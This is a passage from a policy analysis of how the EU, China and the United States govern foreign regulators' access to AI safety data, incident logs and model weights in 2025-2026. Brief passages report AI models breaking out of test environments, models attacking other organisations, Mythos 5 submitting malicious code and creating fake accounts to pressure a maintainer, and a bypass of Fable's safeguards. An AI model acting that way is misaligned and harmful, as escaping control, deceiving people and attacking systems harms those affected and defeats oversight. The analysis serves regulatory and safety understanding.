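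Comments closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the scope is not yet settled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also treats the list as a proposal.

### Whether a Chinese developer could answer a foreign regulator

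No public case shows China using any of these rules to block a demand for AI safety data or model weights. The AI Office has sent requests to Chinese companies, but the Justice Ministry does not appear to have declared them improper. The rules' likely effect therefore has to be inferred from their wording and the two subsidy cases.

A request to test a model through an interface would be the easiest to meet. The draft export controls would not apply. A regulator could open an account, or download the weights if the developer had published them. AISI has tested Kimi K3, and Ding and Anderson report that the model broke out of the test environment. Foreign regulators can still learn a lot about Chinese models this way, but they will learn less if more developers follow Alibaba and keep their best weights private.

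China could more easily block the transfer of safety data. If the logs and test results are stored in China, the developer probably needs approval under Article 36 before sending them to the AI Office. The Justice Ministry could also declare the request improper under Decree 835, as it did for JD.com. That case is a close parallel because the Commission sought information stored in China to judge a company's business in Europe.

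The ministry's stated complaint was that the Commission had asked for too much. On that reasoning, a few questions about one accident involving a model sold in Europe should be less likely to draw an objection than a demand for every incident the developer has recorded. But the ministry has never explained what it considers too much, and it could object for reasons unrelated to the request, such as a trade dispute. The draft export controls are less of an obstacle because they do not list test results or incident logs as such, although a log with detailed methods for finding software flaws might come close to a restricted technology.

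Weights would be the hardest to obtain. If the draft becomes final, a developer will need a licence to send restricted weights to a foreign regulator, and the draft contains no exception for official inspections. The Commerce Ministry could refuse the licence on security grounds without having to argue that Europe lacks jurisdiction. Under the current rules, handing over a copy for examination might not even require registration, because it does not clearly transfer ownership or license the model for use abroad. Article 36 could still apply to weights stored in China.

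An inspection inside China might not need the export licence, because the Commerce Ministry says the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. On this point the draft is narrower than the American directive of June 2026, which covered foreign nationals wherever they were. But China's Export Control Law, which separately governs items such as military and dual-use goods, also covers items that Chinese citizens or organisations provide to foreigners, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The government could close the gap by moving weights onto that law's lists. Foreign officials would still need the government's permission to inspect anything in China, and the Justice Ministry could forbid the developer to help them.

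Moving the company abroad may not help either. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. The case involved a sale, not a request from a regulator, but it suggests that the Chinese government would take an interest in weights or records that a Chinese company had moved abroad shortly before an investigation.

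The new rules could also change how American courts treat Chinese companies. In 2019 the three Chinese banks lost partly because the judge did not believe that China would punish them severely. A prohibition order under Decree 835 would name the company, identify what it must not do and expose it to serious penalties, giving it a much stronger foreign compulsion defence. The defence would be weaker if the ministry had only published a short general notice like the one about JD.com. A judge could also ask whether the company had applied for an exemption, and China's failure to punish anyone so far would still weaken the defence.

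In practice, a Chinese developer would have to ask its government before answering a sensitive foreign request. The government could approve some requests and refuse others, as it did with audit papers. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that China and the United States have made progress in talks on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Commerce Ministry also promises easier technology exports for some joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A regulator that China regards as a partner may therefore receive records that the European Commission cannot get.

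## The European Union's power to demand safety data and model weights, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission can now fine an AI developer that withholds safety data or refuses to open a model to its evaluators. The Commission says the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026 and before then depended on what developers offered.

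### Voluntary access in spring 2026

In May 2026 the Commission wanted to use two models with advanced hacking capabilities, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI volunteered its model, according to ShareCompare (2026), but The Decoder reports that the Commission had not yet decided which of its departments and agencies would use it. The Commission had met Anthropic only four or five times by 11 May, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said those talks were at an earlier stage than the ones with OpenAI. Officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

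OpenAI was offering a security product that European companies and governments would also receive. Even if a request had succeeded, the Commission could have learned only what the model did, not what OpenAI's own testers had found before release. The companies also controlled the timing and the terms. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

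The Commission also depended partly on companies' goodwill to learn of accidents. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the Commission about models that attacked other organisations before either company announced it (The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Developers of the most capable models had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to do so.

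### From questions to fines

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the powers that began in August.

| Provision | What the Commission can require | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information needed to check compliance | Whenever it is assessing a developer's compliance |
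| Article 92 | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | When the information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Compliance with the Act, steps to reduce risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Where necessary and appropriate; steps to reduce risk need an evaluation that raised serious concern |
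| Article 101 | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach or refusal, once the developer has had a chance to answer |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as steps that escalate in sequence. The Commission will probably use them that way, but the Act doesn't always require it to. The AI Office can investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. For example, it can investigate after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model without ever having evaluated it.

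Before making a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If, during talks about corrective measures, the developer of a high-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with settlements in EU competition law. A developer whose home government forbids some kinds of access could use these talks to propose a kind that its government allows.

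Secondary sources disagree about the fine for refusing. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that ignore information requests or deny access. In the consolidated text, however, general-purpose model developers that refuse documents or access face the same 3% ceiling as those that break the safety rules. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, which, as Mondaq explains, covers misleading answers from providers of AI systems. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. If the fine for refusal were a third of the fine for a breach, a developer that had broken the rules would save money by hiding the evidence.

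Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The Commission therefore has less certain leverage than the American judge who set daily fines for the three Chinese banks. But a developer cannot easily wait for the case to expire, because the Commission has five years from the day the refusal ends to impose a fine. Each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in the EU's courts does not count.

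None of these four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. Mondaq describes separate powers to inspect premises and interview people when a company builds both a model and the product that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Officials could use those powers at an office in Dublin, but would need American consent to use them in San Francisco.

### What an access decision must specify

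Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, the tools, the parts of the model it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The decision may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which prevents a developer from granting access but making the model too slow to test thousands of times.

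The European Commission may ask for use of the model through an interface, employee-level access, access to the weights, source code, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The regulation's list is not exhaustive, and access can go beyond what the developer's employees have.

The Commission can ask only for access that is appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. If evaluators want to know whether customers can get past a chatbot's safeguards, an interface is probably enough. If they want to know how well the developer protects its weights from thieves, they need to see the hosting infrastructure but have no obvious use for a copy of the weights. To test what a model does after someone trains its safeguards away, they would need to change the weights, but they could do that on the developer's machines.

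Once the Commission has ordered a suitable form of access, the developer must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" seriously impede the evaluation. For example, it could not give evaluators access to the model but block the prompts they most wanted to try.

### Inspection or a copy of the weights

The regulation does not specify whether the Commission can demand a copy of the weights or only inspect them in place. It uses the phrase "access to model weights" without defining it, so the Commission has to settle the question in each decision, when it sets the technical means and conditions.

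Much of the wording fits inspection better than a handover of the weights. Connection speeds, employee-level permissions, the hosting infrastructure and the Commission's power to have the developer's logging turned off all matter when evaluators work on the developer's systems, but would matter much less if officials had the weights on their own machines.

The text does not rule out a copy of the weights, though, and the Commission may want to be able to use one. In September 2026 it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Such an environment could hold a copy or connect to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the plan does not show which the Commission intends.

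A developer unwilling to hand over a copy of the weights could offer full access on its own machines and argue that this was enough for the evaluation. The Commission would then need a reason to insist on a copy, such as a suspicion that the developer was showing evaluators a safer version of the model than the one customers used, or a need to run tests that the developer could not observe even indirectly. A general preference for having the weights would be a weak reason, because the regulation ties access to the purpose of the evaluation.

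The developer could also argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot extend it. This argument would probably fail, since Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", which is broad enough to include weights. It might be stronger against a demand for a copy, because access does not normally include handing over a copy. The Commission does not appear to have issued any access decision yet, so no court has had to decide the question.

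### Theft, trade secrets and the Commission's safeguards

MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies want industry-led standards. Such standards would give developers more influence over the rules but do little to satisfy a regulator that wants to check whether a company has followed them.

The risk of theft is a better argument against giving the Commission weights. A government system that held copies from several developers would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and a single intrusion could expose them all. Even if the weights stay with the developer, turning off logs means the developer might not notice an intruder using an evaluator's account to copy them. The Commission still has a good reason to want logs turned off, because a developer that can read the evaluators' prompts learns what they are looking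 for.

Trade secrets raise a different concern, because source code and records of failed experiments can save a competitor months of work even if nobody steals the model. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts are the people most likely to understand the secrets, and they may also want to work for other developers.

The regulation requires the Commission to consider whether a candidate expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the candidate had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, promise confidentiality and maintain security procedures that the Commission has assessed before appointing them. A developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but an objection does not automatically stop the evaluation. The Commission may dismiss an expert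 who fails to protect secrets.

A developer's papers might also reach a rival through an investigation of that rival. If the Commission used Anthropic's records as evidence against OpenAI, OpenAI would have a right to see them. The outside lawyers and experts who may read the full text must report joining any company in the same market within three years of the investigation. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. But a developer has to mark its secrets when asked, or the Commission may treat them as public. If the Commission decides to disclose material marked secret, the developer has one week to object.

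These safeguards suit documents, where the main danger is that an official, expert or lawyer will show them to the wrong person, but are weaker for weights. The regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security but sets no security standard for the Commission's own test machines. The AI Office would also have few staff to defend those machines. Agence Europe put the number at 140 in the spring, including 40 working on AI safety, and Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced for its task.

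Developers therefore have a strong case against handing over copies, but a much weaker one against inspection on their own systems. Without inspection, the Commission has to rely heavily on companies' own reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups that makes this point and asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

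### The first requests and the replies

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. A Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by then, so at least some must have gone out before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives.

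Borak describes the requests as a single group, while Mondaq separates the safety questions from the requests for training-data summaries and counts more than 30 companies for the summaries alone. Those companies had also stayed out of informal talks on compliance. Mondaq's account is more precise, and it means the well-known figure of 30 mostly reflects a dispute about copyright and transparency. Safety data was a smaller part of the exercise.

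The Commission sent the safety questions to only some advanced developers. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close contact with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

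Public reports do not identify the questions the Chinese companies received. If the Commission only wanted training-data summaries, which the Act already requires developers to publish, the Chinese government would have little reason to object. A request for security records stored in China would be a much better test of Article 36 of the Data Security Law. No report shows whether any of the companies sought Chinese approval before answering.

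Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public, and that some requests are simple while others rest on a formal decision. Companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system. For general-purpose models, Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and formal requests, and the Commission can fine a developer for failing to answer.

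The leading developers answered. Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the AI Office was analysing their replies, but the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November (ECO). According to Uuk, it asked about the number and location of incidents, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. No American authority appears to have tried to stop the companies from replying.

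Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the replies, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were. The Commission was still reading them in December, and Newsit reports that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Nobody has reported a refusal, but the Commission has asked only for information so far. A request for access to a model would better test whether companies will comply.

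The developers may have a defence that does not depend on their home law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during tests but would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 also makes developers assess risks that arise during a model's development.

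The official's position is reasonable for a model that attacked a European company, but it also concedes a significant limit on the Commission's power. If testing is normally outside the Act, the Commission would struggle to demand the logs of an unreleased model that never left its test environment, even if those logs contained the earliest signs of danger.

### Whether home law excuses a refusal

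Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 contain no exception for a developer whose home government forbids it to comply. The implementing regulation does not help such a developer either, because it makes the developer responsible for removing constraints on the evaluation, and a rule that keeps foreign nationals away from a model is such a constraint. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic’s EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members of the European Parliament had raised American control over access with Anthropic in July.

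In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend Commission demands for emails held in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries had raised a foreign compulsion defence, arguing that Chinese law prevented them from handing the emails over. The ruling was interim and concerned the subsidy rules, so it does not decide how a court would read the AI Act, but it suggests that a developer could not refuse a demand just by citing a foreign ban.

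A developer whose own government bans disclosure could argue that it did not refuse "intentionally or negligently" because it had no lawful choice. This seems unlikely to succeed, since a company that chooses to obey a different government has acted intentionally. The ban should matter more when the Commission sets the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. In the Bank Melli case, the same court told national judges to weigh the losses a company would suffer by obeying EU law instead of American sanctions. A developer that faced prosecution at home could make a similar argument for a small fine.

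The developer's behaviour before the deadline would probably count as well. The Commission must take account of all relevant facts, law and interests when it sets a time limit, and it can extend the limit if the developer gives good reasons in advance. A developer could ask for time to apply for an American export licence or for Chinese approval. The Commission could refuse if the delay would harm the investigation, which is likely after a serious accident. It could also change the conditions of access, for example by appointing an independent expert whom the home government would allow to see the model, but that government might still forbid the expert to send the results to the Commission.

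A foreign ban probably would not cancel the duty to comply, although it could lower the fine and lead the Commission to accept less than it first requested. The Commission has a reason to limit such concessions, because if a foreign ban always excused a refusal, any government could remove its developers from European supervision by passing one.

### Developers with few assets in Europe

A fine only works if the Commission can collect it or the developer wants to keep doing business in Europe. In a case against the Chinese-owned retailer Temu, the Commission sent inspectors to Ireland in December 2025. It later reached a preliminary view that Temu had failed to provide several of the records the inspectors requested, according to Sorainen (2026). The Commission could not carry out such an inspection if a developer had no European office. The Act lets a representative answer requests on a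 developer's behalf, but Article 101 allows fines only on the developer.

The Commission's stronger threat is to take the model off the market. In September 2026 Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer with many paying customers in Europe would take this seriously even if it kept no money there. The threat is weaker against a developer that ignores the Commission altogether, because Article 93 is addressed to the developer and the penalty for ignoring a withdrawal request is another fine.

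The Commission would then need help from companies that do have assets in Europe. Meike Kamp, a German data protection commissioner, tried this against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. In May, Kamp told DeepSeek to meet the rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June Kamp turned to Apple and Google, which could remove the app from their German stores (Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*). Cloud companies that sell access to a foreign model could face similar pressure, although Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no direct power over them.

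Removing an app or a cloud service does not remove weights that people have already downloaded. European companies could keep running their own copies of an open-weight Chinese model after a recall, and the developer might earn nothing from those copies anyway. If the developer refused to release its incident logs, the Commission could test the public weights itself, but it would have few ways left to make the developer hand the logs over.

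## American controls on sharing models with foreign governments, 2025 to 2026

The US government can make it a crime for an American developer to open a model to the European Commission's evaluators, even though the Commission can fine the developer for refusing. It can do this through export controls, without a blocking statute. If a model's weights need an export licence, the developer cannot lawfully give them to a foreign regulator until American officials approve, even if the regulator has ordered the developer to hand them over.

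The Commerce Department has tried two ways to control the sharing of AI models with foreign governments. In January 2025 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a general rule on model weights but has never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricted two Anthropic models by letter and withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

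The outgoing Biden administration announced the 2025 rule mainly to control where companies could send advanced chips, but the rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models to any other country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly double the figure for the most advanced models of the time. China's draft export list of October 2026 uses almost the same threshold.

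The rule did not restrict open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than was needed to match the best open model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. This makes sense because restricting a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one.

A foreign regulator's access to model weights depended mainly on where it was headquartered. The rule named 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Belgium. A developer could send weights without a licence to an organisation headquartered in one of them, provided the weights stayed in a facility that met American security standards. BIS would normally refuse a licence for organisations headquartered elsewhere.

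Read literally, this exception would have covered AISI in London and the AI Office in Brussels, although its drafters probably had companies in mind. It would not have covered ENISA, which is based in Athens, because Greece was not on the list. The AI Office would also have had to secure its test machines to an American standard before a developer could send it anything.

The rule also applied to some foreign developers. If a company abroad trained a large enough closed model on advanced chips subject to American export controls, the weights came under American jurisdiction. The French developer Mistral could have needed an American licence to give the weights of such a model to a regulator in Brazil.

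In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to National Law Review, however, the Commerce Department only issued a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. The text was still in the federal regulations in July 2026. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule and should have gone to Congress. The Commerce Department planned to issue a replacement by the end of September 2026 that would formally rescind the old text. Until it does, it could resume enforcing the old text without notice.

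A developer that sends weights abroad could still breach an unenforced rule. But if it cited that rule to the European Commission as a reason to refuse, it would have to admit that its own government had promised not to apply it. American judges largely discounted the French blocking statute for a similar reason.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can control an export without a general rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately and privately imposes a licence requirement on that company. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was the first to cover access to AI models. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted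 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick gave two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- A BIS regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

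The second ground fits the letter poorly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. In American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

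Lutnick may have reasoned that a model available in Seoul or Athens could reach Beijing. This concern had some basis. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. But that was a reason to check particular partners, and a much weaker reason to cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency.

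Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the first ground in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter the department had issued did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

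The evidence behind that evaluation is still disputed. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass turned the model into something like a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

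In June Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including American customers, because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to relent. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about nationality, according to HSF Kramer. This could make a future order worse for foreign agencies, because if Anthropic can exclude only foreigners, there will be less pressure in Washington to lift the restriction.

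### Who got the models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions. The exemption allowed a French engineer at a listed American company to use Mythos 5, but not a French official at ENISA. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

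EU Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had already complained to the Trump administration about the ban, and EU officials discussed it in Washington that week, PYMNTS reports. Virkkunen argued that Europe needed such models to find weaknesses in its technology supply chains. The exemptions of 26 June do not seem to have included any European agency.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. A company promise therefore replaced the legal restriction on Mythos 5. The promise must have allowed exceptions or loosened quickly, because AISI was testing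 the model in July (AISI, 2026) and ENISA was testing it by September.

Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Foreign agencies therefore regained access with no assurance of keeping it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

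When an official in Athens queries a model on an American server, the weights stay in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. This did not previously require an export licence. Whether BIS can require one depends largely on the meaning of "release" in its regulations. Under those regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

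Harvard Law Review argues that a model is not released when it answers a question. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely being able to access the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The regulations also exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from the rule on deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

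An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

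One possible answer for the government is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way, so it would struggle to argue that remote use transfers nothing. But reconstructing source code from object code is also possible in principle, and the regulations do not treat that possibility as a deemed export.

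The other answer, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some replies are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks, so a reply with working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and almost everything people ask them is harmless. For this theory to justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous replies from foreign users.

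The critics have the better argument about ordinary use, but their argument is weaker for a thorough foreign evaluation. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat the weights as the part of a model that best fits export law, and the European Commission can ask to inspect and change the weights. An evaluator who does that in San Francisco sees much more of the technology than a customer does, so the American government's legal grounds for stopping a foreign regulator get stronger as the regulator seeks deeper access.

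No court seems to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. But Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

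Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) concludes that defying BIS may be too damaging for a company even where the agency's authority is unclear. A letter of doubtful legality can therefore keep a model from a foreign regulator as effectively as a valid one, at least for a few weeks, but it may protect the company less well afterwards. If the European Commission fined a developer for refusing access, a European court could ask why the developer had not challenged the American order, and the developer might have only a confidential letter to prove that the order existed.

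### Test results and incident logs

American export law gives the government much less control over safety data than over models. The table compares what a developer of a large closed model would have needed under the 2025 rule, if BIS had enforced it, with the requirements under the June letter.

| What the foreign regulator wants | 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | A licence, unless the regulator is based in a listed ally and stores the weights securely | A licence |
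| Inspection of the weights at the developer's American office | Probably a licence, unless the inspectors are permanent employees of a body based in a listed ally | A licence |
| Use of the model through an interface | No licence | A licence |
| Evaluation results and incident logs | No licence in most cases | No licence in most cases |

The last row follows from the definition of technology. The 2018 Act covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the BIS regulations have a similar test. A record of when a model broke out of its test environment, which company it attacked and how long it ran does not help anyone build or run the model. Lutnick's letter also named only the two models. Anthropic could probably have sent ENISA its test reports on Fable 5 while the model itself was unavailable.

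Some records are harder to classify. A log might contain working code for attacking a piece of software, or an internal report might describe the model's training in enough detail to help a competitor. Either could count as controlled technology if it helps someone develop or use an item that is itself controlled. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the consequences could extend far beyond Anthropic. For example, papers on how to develop a controlled model might also need a licence.

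A developer could usually solve this problem by removing the dangerous passages and sending the rest. If the US government wanted to keep ordinary incident records from a foreign regulator, it would need a different kind of law.

### The September request about AISI

Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. When the company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave the model only to approved American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

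On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had made such a request and had sent it to OpenAI as well. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

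Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but had said when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. OpenAI's response is less clear. AISI tested the company's GPT-6 Astra shortly before release, which might suggest that OpenAI ignored the request. But the request may have come later, or the Americans may have finished their own tests first.

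The British government avoided a public quarrel. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint. A government spokesperson said the risks crossed national borders and Britain would keep working with the United States. Officials were more worried in private. The Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

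The White House seems to have reversed the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

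Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan was also "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the newest models, though that does not establish that it already had them. AISI has probably regained at least some of its access, but neither report says that it has received Mythos 5.1.

Neither company would have broken any law by refusing the request, whereas Anthropic had faced criminal penalties in June. But both were still under pressure to agree. In July Kessler had told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary system for reviewing new models. BIS's use of those tools had taken Anthropic's two best products off the market within hours, and Anthropic had promised to coordinate its future releases.

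A request can suit the government better than an order because it leaves no licence decision for a court to review and no legal theory to defend. A request would not excuse a developer that refused a binding demand from the AI Office, but the developer could ask the Commerce Department to turn the request into an "is informed" letter. The department showed in June that it can act in an afternoon.

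### Whether the United States should test first

The security case for American priority is strongest for models that are good at hacking. Mythos found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, and it reportedly also found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems, according to HSF Kramer. A foreign agency with early access could find the same flaws before the Americans had fixed them. Even a close ally might be tempted to keep some of them secret for its own intelligence work.

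During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted. Models had also escaped from tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the incident is a good reason to demand better security from anyone who tests these models, not to exclude the British in particular.

One argument against delay is that the US government has few evaluators. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff, and its total funding since 2024 is about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. Fable's history suggests that more testers are useful. American officials, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards before the launch. The bypass that led to the June letter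 still emerged within days, and a smaller group would probably have missed more.

The two institutes can also work together quickly. In July, they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a week after its release (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

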